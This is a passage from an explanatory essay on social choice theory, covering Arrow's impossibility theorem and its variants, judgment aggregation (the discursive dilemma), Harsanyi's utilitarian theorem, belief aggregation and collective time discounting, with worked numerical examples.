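- The council does not prefer no pool to a large one. A large pool is then at least as good as none, and a small pool is better than a large one, so by transitivity a small pool is better than none. Only Tom wants this, so Tom's power spreads to every pair.

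One can split any coalition of two or more people this way by giving one part Rosa's ranking, the other part Tom's, and everyone outside the coalition Priya's. The whole group is decisive by weak Pareto, so splitting it repeatedly leaves a decisive coalition of one person, who is a dictator.

### What the theorem does not predict

Arrow's theorem assumes that every member has coherent preferences, so the group's failure is not caused by incoherent members. Allowing some members to have cyclic preferences would not help, because the rule for combining preferences would still have to handle every combination of coherent preferences.

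Arrow's theorem is about whether a rule can guarantee coherence, and a rule fails to do so if even one combination of individual rankings makes the group's preferences incoherent. The theorem does not cover how often such combinations arise, so it does not conflict with the rarity of cycles in national elections or with the finding that the wine tasters' pooled votes became more consistent as the panel grew.

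### Asking for less than a full ranking

A group may not need a complete and transitive ranking to choose. For example, we can require only strict preference to be transitive, and not indifference. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this weaker requirement is compatible with Arrow's other conditions. Under one rule that meets all these conditions, the group prefers one option to another if every member does, and otherwise treats the two as tied.

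Suppose Rosa and Tom decide by this rule without Priya. They agree that a small pool is better than a large one, but disagree about whether either is better than none. "No pool" therefore ties with both, although the small pool beats the large one. This resembles the drinker who cannot tell neighbouring cups of coffee apart but can tell the first from the last. The group's strict preferences don't form a cycle, but the rule doesn't settle whether to build a pool.

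The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as a set of members with two powers. If all of them prefer A to B, the group does too, and if even one of them prefers A to B, the group cannot prefer B to A. The oligarchy may be the whole group, giving everyone a veto, or a single person, who is then a dictator.

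Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1972 that only a dictatorship is possible in a group of three or more if the rule must also break ties as majority rule does, in favour of any option that a member shifts towards. An oligarchy of several people fails this requirement. If two oligarchs disagree about A and B, the group is tied. When a third member shifts towards A, the tie should break in A's favour, but the oligarch who prefers B can veto that.

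A still weaker requirement is that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle. The group may then prefer A to B and B to C while treating A and C as tied. A committee of four choosing among three options can meet this requirement by preferring one option to another only when at least three members do. A cycle of three preferences would need nine votes, three for each preference. But a member with a transitive ranking can support at most two of the three preferences, so four members can supply at most eight votes.

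A fourth option removes this protection. A cycle now needs twelve votes, three for each of its four comparisons, and each of the four members can supply three. If the members rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then three of the four prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. Requiring unanimity would prevent the cycle but give each member a veto. In general, ruling out cycles among k options requires a vote share greater than (k − 1)/k.

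Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein found that vetoes are hard to avoid even with three options. Suppose a group of four or more uses a rule that never produces a cycle and meets Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence. Suppose also that, as under majority rule, a tie between two options is broken whenever a member shifts towards one of them. At least one member must then have a veto. The three-out-of-four rule avoids this result only because it can leave two options tied after such a shift.

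Banning cycles can also conflict with letting people make private decisions for themselves. In Sen's 1970 example, two people called Lewd and Prude consider who should read a scandalous novel. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then himself, then nobody. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. If each man decides about his own reading, society must rank Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, and respecting that agreement completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each settle one matter of their own. Critics reply that a right to decide what one reads is not a right to determine society's ranking.

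### Dropping Arrow's independence condition

The Borda count always returns a transitive ranking because it ranks options by score. Each member gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose three members of a five-person committee rank the candidates A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| | Points from the three members | Points from the two members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
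| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B comes first, but if C withdraws, A wins by three points to two. Every member thinks C is worse than B, and no member changes their mind about A and B, yet whether A or B wins depends on C's presence. C works like the decoy nests that swayed isolated ants, except that the ants changed their own preferences when they saw the decoy, whereas this reversal is an aggregation effect, produced by the counting alone.

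The same example shows how the Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition. A's total rises to eight if all three candidates remain and the two members change their ranking to B, A, C. B's total stays at seven, so A now comes first. The group has reversed its ranking of A and B, even though every member still ranks those two as before.

Giving up independence therefore lets a group rank each list of options transitively, but its rankings of different lists can conflict. In this case the group did not need to give up independence, because majority rule gives the transitive ranking A, B, C. The committee could make its choices consistent by scoring a fixed list of candidates, including unavailable ones, and choosing the available one with the highest score. But its choice between A and B would then depend on who had drawn up the list.

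The Borda count does satisfy a weaker version of the condition, which *Aggregation* states for the choice of a winner. If every member keeps the same order between A and B and the same number of options between them, a change elsewhere in the rankings should never replace A with B as the winner. This weaker version allows the count to use the distance between two options in a member's ranking as a rough sign of how strongly the member prefers one to the other. In the committee, the two members who ranked C between B and A may have strongly preferred B. But the distance also depends on which candidates are standing, and adding several candidates much like C would increase it without changing anyone's feelings.

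Gerry Mackie has argued that Arrow's independence condition excludes useful information. Applied to the 2000 American presidential election, it requires the group's ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, although Nader was on the ballot. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives a different reason for rejecting the condition. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To know whether either envies the other, we need to know whether each would prefer the other's basket. Independence bars the group from using those preferences when it compares this division with any division other than the swap.

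The main practical argument for independence is that without it, voters can gain by lying. If the two members really rank the candidates B, A, C, then A wins when they vote honestly, but they can make B win by pretending to rank A last. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his method was intended for honest people. Nicholas of Cusa, who recommended a similar method in the fifteenth century for electing Holy Roman Emperors, wanted voters to swear to tell the truth. Other voting methods have the same weakness. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule always picks a single winner, and at least three options can win, then some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences unless the rule is a dictatorship.

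Voters can also supply more than a ranking. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed in 2007 that voters give each option a grade, such as "good" or "poor", and that the group rank the options by their median grades. This method meets all five of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades instead of rankings. It works because, as in the ant colony's choice of a nest, each option's score depends on a standard that does not change when other options appear.

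Choosing the option with the highest median grade can overrule a majority. Suppose one voter grades A excellent and B poor, a second grades A good and B excellent, and a third grades A poor and B acceptable. Two of the three prefer B, but A wins because its median grade is "good" and B's is "acceptable". The method also assumes that voters mean the same thing by each grade. If one voter's "good" may be another's "acceptable", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings do, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. Adding up people's utilities raises a similar problem of comparison, discussed in the next section.

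### Buchanan's objection

Arrow argued that a group's ranking must be transitive if it is to "reflect rational choice-making". In 1954 James Buchanan objected to the demand for a group ranking, arguing that Arrow was transferring a property of individual choice to a group. He wrote that voting and markets rest on an individualism that "presumes no social utility" (quoted by the blogger DBx in *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). A guide to Buchanan's work from Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of two neighbours who each try to satisfy their own preferences but are not together trying to maximise any single thing. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock later argued in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter available on Econlib, that the demand for group rationality makes sense only if one thinks of society as a kind of organism.

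In the second edition of his book, Arrow gave a different reason for wanting transitivity, which does not treat the group as a person. A transitive ranking makes the group's choice independent of the path that leads to it. The economist Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973. Suppose a committee divides the candidates into shortlists, picks the best from each, and then chooses among those it has picked. If its majority preferences form the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A, the result depends on the shortlists:

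| Shortlists | Picked from each | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; B and C | A; B | A |
| A and C; B and C | C; B | B |

The members have reason to dislike this even if the committee has no mind of its own, since whoever draws up the shortlists can decide the outcome. But Plott also showed that transitive strict preference is enough for path independence, even if the full ranking is not transitive. Arrow's second argument therefore supports only this weaker requirement, and Gibbard's theorem shows that any group that meets it while keeping Arrow's other conditions must be ruled by an oligarchy.

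Sen agreed with part of Buchanan's criticism. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that one cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without considering the chooser's aims, values or norms. For example, the choices of the guest who leaves the last apple look inconsistent only if one ignores his manners. Sen then proved a version of Arrow's theorem that does not require the group's choices to be internally consistent. This weakens Buchanan's objection, because some of the conditions that people want a voting rule to meet still conflict even if one rejects the idea of a rational group.

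A third reply is that some groups have to be coherent because they act over time and must answer for what they have said. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will raise defence spending, each time after a majority vote. If the majority then votes in September against cutting other spending, the party may have three popular policies that it cannot carry out together. Its voters can fairly complain, whether or not the party is anything more than its members. This reply applies to parties, courts and companies, which make commitments, but has little force for an electorate or a market, the cases Buchanan had in mind.

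### Three judges and a contract

The party's problem concerns judgements on connected questions rather than a ranking of options, so coherence here means logical consistency. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

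| | Was there a valid contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This can happen because different majorities support the two premises, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

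Condorcet's cycle has the same structure, as List and Pettit (2004) pointed out. One can treat each councillor's ranking as a set of judgements, such as "no pool is better than a small pool" and "a small pool is better than a large one". Transitivity connects these judgements as contract law connects the judges' verdicts.

Any two majorities share at least one member. If a majority accepts one statement and another majority accepts a second, somebody accepts both, so the two statements cannot contradict each other unless that person is inconsistent. Three majorities may have no member in common, so majority voting on each question can produce inconsistent group judgments exactly when the agenda contains three or more statements that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is dropped. Franz Dietrich and List proved this general result in 2007, as did Klaus Nehring and Clemens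 Puppe.

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit asked whether any other procedure could do better than majority voting. They required the group's judgements to be complete, so that it accepts each statement or its negation; consistent, so that it never accepts both; and deductively closed, so that it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. They assumed that each member's judgements also meet these standards, and set three conditions for the procedure:

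- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of such judgements.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members exchange their judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer on each statement depends only on the members' answers on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

List and Pettit proved that no procedure meets all these requirements when the agenda includes two independent statements, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction. The three judges' case shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat any two statements with equal support alike. Each of these statements is accepted by two judges: "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach", and "there was not both a valid contract and a breach". The court must therefore accept or reject all three.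 If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach, which contradicts its rejection of the first two statements.

We can extend the argument to any larger odd number of judges by adding pairs in which one judge accepts both premises and the other rejects both. The failure is simpler with an even number of judges. If half think there was both a contract and a breach and half think there was not, the court must accept both the statement and its negation, or neither.

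As with Arrow's theorem, a group can avoid the impossibility by giving up one of the requirements. It can give up anonymity and let one person decide, or give that person power only when the majority's judgements conflict. List and Pettit note that company directors often have a role like this, unless shareholders revolt. A group can also give up completeness by accepting a statement only if a large enough share of the members does. If there are k questions, a share greater than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency, for the same reason that it prevents cycles among k options. With ten questions, however, the group needs more than 90 per cent support to settle any of them, so it may be unable to decide much.

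Sometimes the members' judgements make these sacrifices unnecessary. List showed that majority voting is consistent if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The member in the middle then agrees with the majority on every question, so the group's judgements are as consistent as that person's. This condition resembles single-peakedness, but it orders the people instead of the options.

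### Letting the premises decide

A group can also give up systematicity by treating some questions as more basic than others. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote only on whether there was a valid contract and whether there was a breach, and the court applies the law to those two answers to decide liability. In the example, it finds the defendant liable, and its three judgements are consistent because the third follows from the other two.

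The premise-based procedure gives consistent verdicts even if the judges are inconsistent. Suppose all three accept that there was a contract and a breach, but feel sorry for the defendant and would vote against liability. Majority voting on all three questions would reproduce their inconsistency. Under the premise-based procedure, their views on liability don't count, so the court finds the defendant liable, in line with its findings on the contract and the breach. This matters in practice because real people, as List and Pettit acknowledge, will often be less consistent than their theorem assumes.

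Pooling the wine tasters' votes failed when they shared a bias, but the premise-based procedure removes even an inconsistency that every judge shares, because it ignores their opinions on the conclusion and derives the conclusion from their votes on the premises. It requires only that the premises be logically independent, so that any combination of answers to them is possible, and that the group have a way to break ties.

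A coherent group may reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Is the danger serious? | Is the device effective? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
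|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, so under the premise-based procedure the workers give up their pay rise, although all three oppose giving it up and each is consistent. Voting directly on the pay rise would follow their unanimous view, but then they could not justify the decision by their majority judgements on the premises. The group would have to reject one of those premises to be consistent, and the vote on the pay rise does not show which.

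The procedure also requires the group to agree on which questions are the premises, and logic does not always settle this. One worker may start from the three questions and use the answers to decide whether the sacrifice is worthwhile. Another may be more confident that the sacrifice is a mistake than about the answer to any of the three questions, and so conclude that at least one of the premises must be false.

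### Who controls the procedure

List and Pettit regard procedures like this as evidence that some groups are agents. The workers all oppose giving up the pay rise, so the company's decision to give it up cannot come simply from their views on that question. On this account, one has to explain the decision by the company's own judgements about danger, effectiveness and cost, which the procedure keeps consistent.

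Moen objects that this explanation leaves out the people who choose the procedure. The French constituent assembly's choice depended on whether it voted on the number of chambers or on the reasons. A reactionary who controlled the agenda would therefore have chosen a vote on the number of chambers, while a moderate would have chosen a vote on the reasons. The assembly's apparent reasons would then reflect one faction's strategy.

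Members can also misreport their judgements. If the assembly had voted on the reasons, the reactionaries could have voted against their own belief that two chambers would bring stability. They and the radicals, who sincerely rejected that belief, would have formed a majority, leaving the assembly with no reason to choose two chambers. Moen cites a general theorem by Dietrich and List. On connected questions, a procedure must be a dictatorship if it handles every combination of judgements, responds to the members' views, always gives consistent results and never rewards misreporting.

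Even if Moen is right, the group's consistency is still useful. A supplier who signs a contract with the company needs the company's commitments to be consistent, even if one faction of workers arranged the vote.

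## What happens when utilities, beliefs and discount rates are averaged

Arrow's theorem applies to groups that know only how their members rank the options. If a group also knows how strongly each member prefers one option to another, it can add up their utilities instead of counting votes. This works well when members agree about probabilities and discount the future at the same rate. When they differ on either, the group may have to violate expected utility theory, make choices that are inconsistent over time, or overrule a unanimous preference.

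### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with a positive weight for each. The conditions are that the group and all its members follow expected utility theory, that they assign the same probabilities to events, and that the group respects unanimity. Respecting unanimity means that if every member finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one member also strictly prefers it, so does the group.

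In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove this for two people sharing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so the utility of a banana can be set at 1 and that of a coconut at 0. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60 per cent chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise, so an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her. A strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob. The group's utility is set at zero when both get coconuts.

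1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chance of the same fruit in both tosses, so both are indifferent, and so is the group.
2. Because the group follows expected utility theory, it values each toss at the average of its two outcomes. The utility of the apple and the strawberry together must therefore equal the utility of Ann's apple with a coconut for Bob, plus that of Bob's strawberry with a coconut for Ann.
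3. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, only Ann cares what she gets, so the group must share her indifference between the apple and the 60 per cent chance of a banana. It therefore values her apple at 0.6 times what it values her banana. The group's value for Ann's banana is her weight in the sum, and Bob's weight works in the same way.

The sum of individual utilities stays coherent because each option's score does not depend on the other options, as in an ant colony's choice of nest. The group also follows expected utility theory, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Similarly, averages of coherent probabilities stay coherent because the set of coherent probabilities is convex.

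### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose the three councillors who disagreed about a swimming pool each report their utilities, giving 1 to their first choice and 0 to their last.

| | No pool | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Priya | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The majority's preferences form a cycle, but the totals rank the large pool first, the small pool second and no pool last. But if Rosa's utilities count double, no pool comes first, with a total of 2.3. If Priya's count half, the small pool comes first, with a total of 1.4. Any fixed weights give the council coherent preferences, but whoever sets the weights can choose the result, just as the chair could by setting the order of the votes.

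The councillors' choices cannot determine the weights, because a utility scale has no natural unit. Rosa would make the same choices if her utilities ran from 0 to 2. Many economists therefore reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, whose unit was the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, on this method, a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income.

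Harsanyi answered that a group that meets the conditions must act as if it made such comparisons, even if it lacks the facts to make them. He compared such a group to a rational person who has to act on some probability without much evidence for it. This is a good defence of using weights, but it doesn't help a council choose them.

Amartya Sen objected that the theorem concerns utilities, which represent choices under risk, rather than well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of about 3.2. The group then prefers the equal division, although total well-being is the same. So the theorem supports maximising total well-being only if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being. If they should be cautious,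 it supports giving priority to the worse off.

### Diamond's fairness objection

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) argues that Harsanyi's weighted average underlies most applied welfare analysis and can overlook how benefits are distributed. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond made a related objection about the distribution of chances. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally. The total utility is the same whichever patient gets it, so expected utility theory requires the hospital to be indifferent between giving it to the first patient outright and tossing a coin. Most people think the coin toss is better because it is fair.

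The philosopher John Broome replies that the outcomes should be described in more detail. Getting no kidney after a fair toss is different from getting no kidney because the hospital never considered you. This is the same defence given for the guest who left the last apple, and it needs the same limit. Harsanyi doubted that artificial lotteries make a decision fairer, and argued that giving them moral weight would lead to highly counterintuitive policies.

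In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) instead gave up the independence rule for the group. In their version of the theorem, the group's welfare is a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. One such function for two people is the sum of their expected utilities plus the product. If a kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients, giving it to the first scores 1 + 0 + (1 × 0) = 1, while tossing a coin for it scores ½ + ½ + (½ × ½) = 1.25.

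This captures the preference for fairness but can make choices inconsistent over time. Once the coin favours the first patient, giving that patient the kidney scores 1 but tossing again scores 1.25, so a hospital that reapplied the formula after each toss would keep tossing. To stop, it has to count the first toss as part of what makes the outcome fair, which again requires Broome's finer descriptions.

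### When members agree for opposite reasons

Harsanyi assumed that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what can go wrong without that assumption. Two gentlemen are considering a duel, and either can back out. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. For each of them, the duel has an expected utility of

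0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10,

so both prefer it to no duel.

A group that weights the two men's utilities equally should rank the duel below no duel, whatever it believes about the result. One man will win and the other will die, so the total utility is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins. To rank the duel above no duel, as unanimity requires, the group would have to give one man more than 97 per cent of the weight both when averaging utilities and when averaging beliefs.

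Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that a group without a dictator cannot, in general, combine its members' beliefs and values separately, follow expected utility theory and also respect every unanimous preference. Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 for groups whose members' beliefs and utilities differ sufficiently. If such a group has to respect only unanimous strict preferences, it must take its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, and side with any member who has a strict preference when no one has the opposite preference, no solution exists.

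Cases like the duel are easy to construct. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin considers two members who disagree about which of two outcomes is better and which of two events is more likely. If a bet gives the first member's favourite outcome when the event he expects happens, and the second member's favourite when it doesn't, both prefer it to the reverse bet. In the standard theory of subjective probability, any difference in beliefs is enough to produce such cases if the members also rank some pair of outcomes oppositely.

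Mongin also gives a political example. Everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, and look forward to that. The others value that way of life, and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that because these reasons contradict each other, the agreement gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge, though it gives no reason against the bridge either.

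### Which agreements a group should respect

Gilboa and colleagues keep expected utility theory and weaken the unanimity condition. The group has to respect unanimous indifference only between options for which all members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The weights on beliefs add up to one, and further conditions ensure that no weight is negative. In the duel, a group that weights both men equally gives each an even chance of winning and prefers no duel. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that it should be stopped.

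This reply is persuasive because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be mistaken. If one gentleman likes tea and the other coffee, they can exchange drinks and both be better off, but they cannot both be 85 per cent likely to win the same duel. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this into a test. An agreement counts only if there is a single belief that would justify every member's preference if they all held it. The duel fails because each man needs more than a five-in-six chance of winning, and no single belief can give both men that chance. Two investors who put a firm's chance of success at 60 and 90 per cent pass if both would back it at any chance of 50 per cent or more.

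Another approach has the group respect agreement between people with the same tastes, even if their beliefs differ. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a theorem of this kind by Danan and colleagues, in which the group and its members may each hold a range of probabilities. The group must again add up its members' utilities, and every probability it considers must be a weighted average of probabilities its members hold.

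But even agreement about probabilities can mislead a group. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. One ball in ten is white, and both people happen to draw a white one. Each thinks the other probably drew a black ball, and so gives a 10 per cent chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. The average is also 10 per cent. Yet anyone who hears both estimates can work out that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem of "complementary ignorance" against the condition of Gilboa and colleagues. In this example, the two people can solve the problem by telling each other their estimates.

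Averaged beliefs can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose two detectives have three suspects, and then learn that C has an alibi.

| | A | B | C | A, after C's alibi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective 1 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Detective 2 | 72% | 8% | 20% | 90% |
| Average | 41% | 9% | 50% | 82% or 70% |

If the team updates its earlier average, it gives A a chance of 41/50, or 82 per cent. If it averages the detectives' new opinions equally, it gets 70 per cent. The first method in effect shifts weight to Detective 2, who had thought C four times as likely to be innocent as Detective 1 had. The team can stay consistent by giving Detective 1's new opinion a weight of 20 per cent and Detective 2's a weight of 80 per cent. It can also use a geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities, takes a root and rescales the results. That gives 75 per cent whether the team averages or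 updates first. Dietrich proved a theorem in 2021 that supports weighted geometric averages for this reason.

### When members discount the future at different rates

Differences in patience raise a similar problem. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 counts a benefit next period at 90 per cent of its value and a benefit in two periods at 81 per cent. Suppose another member has a discount factor of 0.5. The table shows how the two members value four benefits, in units of utility.

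| Benefit | Patient member (0.9) | Impatient member (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 next period | 12.6 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 10 next period | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 14 in two periods | 11.34 | 3.5 | 7.42 |

The patient member always waits for the 14, and the impatient member always takes the 10. But their average puts 10 now above 14 next period, and 14 in two periods above 10 in one. If the group averages again each period, it will plan to wait for the 14, then take the 10 once it is available.

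This happens for the same reason that the analysts' average price and quantity were inconsistent with their average revenue. The average discount factor is 0.7, and 0.7 squared is 0.49, but the average weight on a benefit two periods away is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. The impatient member's weights shrink faster, so the patient member dominates decisions about later periods. For benefits ten periods away, the patient member accounts for 99.7 per cent of the combined weight.

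Economists call this pattern present bias. Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that every weighted sum of members' utilities is present-biased if members share the same utility function and at least two with different discount factors have positive weight. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a benefit t periods away at 1/(1 + t) of its full value. This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula that psychologists and economists often use to describe impulsive individuals.

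### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The group could avoid reversals by using the average discount factor, 0.7, for every period. But it would then sometimes overrule both members. Suppose they can have 140 next period, or 47 now and another 100 in two periods.

| | 140 next period | 47 now and 100 in two periods |
|---|---|---|
| Patient member (0.9) | 126 | 128 |
| Impatient member (0.5) | 70 | 72 |
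| Group using 0.7 | 98 | 96 |

The group prefers the single payment even though both members prefer the divided one. The impatient member prefers the divided payment because some of it comes early, and the patient member prefers it because the total is larger.

Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem is general. Suppose members with different discount factors must choose one stream of benefits for everyone. If the group ranks streams by a smooth utility function, respects unanimity and is consistent over time, it must adopt the discount factor and utility function of a single member. Consistency here means, among other things, that postponing two streams equally never changes which one the group prefers. That member need not be the same person in every group. The theorem requires more than two periods, because with only two, using the average discount factor never overrules a unanimous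 preference.

Majority voting does not solve the problem. The member with the median discount factor does not necessarily decide the outcome, unlike the median voter when preferences are single-peaked. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, with numbers added here, three members with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1 vote on three plans.

| Benefits in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Value at 0 | Value at ½ | Value at 1 |
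|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Plan B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Plan C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences are therefore intransitive, even though the members differ only in patience. Such cycles exist whenever no majority shares a discount factor and the range of possible plans is wide enough.

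### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment, which they published as *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. After each choice, a computer paired the subjects at random and gave each a random role in the group. Each subject received what their partner's choice gave that role, so a subject's choices affected only other people's earnings. Subjects earned $39 on average, plus $5 for attending.

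The researchers simulated delays instead of making subjects wait for their money, because they wanted to control how much each group member discounted the future, and people facing real delays can borrow or save. They used blue, red and grey tokens to represent three periods and gave each member a different exchange rate. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. In the main sessions, subjects saw only the resulting payments. In control sessions, subjects saw the tokens and discount factors, and chose in much the same way as subjects in the main sessions.

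The table shows one choice and its delayed version. Member 1 had a discount factor of 0.2 and Member 2 of 0.9.

| Tokens | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 in the first period | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 in the second period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 in the second period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 in the third period | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the total takes the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second. More than a third of the subjects did this. Across three such pairs of choices, 75 per cent of subjects showed present bias and only one of the 60 was consistent. The rest showed the opposite bias or a mixture. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality.

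The experiment shows that people who try to balance several members' interests reproduce the reversal that the arithmetic predicts. The planners were not giving in to temptation, since they gained nothing from the early payments and most never saw a date.

### Millner and Heal's reply

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines separate properties. They distinguish time consistency, which means keeping to one's plans, from two others:

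- **Stationarity:** from today's point of view, postponing two options equally does not change which is better.
- **Time invariance:** the group judges future options in the same way whatever the calendar date.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Members with constant discount factors satisfy all three, but a group that gives weight to members with different discount factors cannot satisfy stationarity. It can still be time consistent if it gives up time invariance.

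To do this, the group must change its members' weights each period in proportion to their discount factors. Suppose the patient and impatient members start with equal weights. One period later, their weights must be in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, or about 64 to 36 per cent. The group then values 14 next period at 14 × (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5), or about 10.6, so it still prefers its plan to wait over taking 10 now. The detectives also stayed consistent by shifting weight, in their case after new evidence.

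Millner and Heal defend the changing weights with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent most of her share and patient Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner looks only at the future, so it takes money from Bertha to make the shares equal again. A time-consistent planner counts what each has enjoyed since the inheritance and leaves Bertha's savings alone. Most people would find the second planner fairer.

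The disadvantage is that the group must permanently treat one date as special, as Millner and Heal's earlier *Collective intertemporal choice* (2015) acknowledges. Two groups with identical members and options can make different choices because one was founded earlier. The patient member also eventually decides almost everything. *Temptation and self‐control for the impure benevolent planner* (Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka, 2023) notes that a less patient majority may eventually object, and that it is debatable whether a planner could keep to the original plan.

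Changing weights are less plausible when the group's membership changes. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract. They have little reason to give their impatient members less influence based on a date before they were born. So Millner and Heal expect decisions in such cases to be time-invariant and therefore inconsistent.

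They also object that the laboratory experiment tested only stationarity, because each subject made a set of one-off choices. To test time consistency, the experimenters would have had to pay the first period's benefits and then ask the same planner whether to continue with the plan. Millner and Heal cite some evidence from real households, a study of spending by Adams and colleagues (2014). It strongly rejected a model with one discount factor and fixed weights, while the data often fitted a model in which the weights change as time consistency requires.

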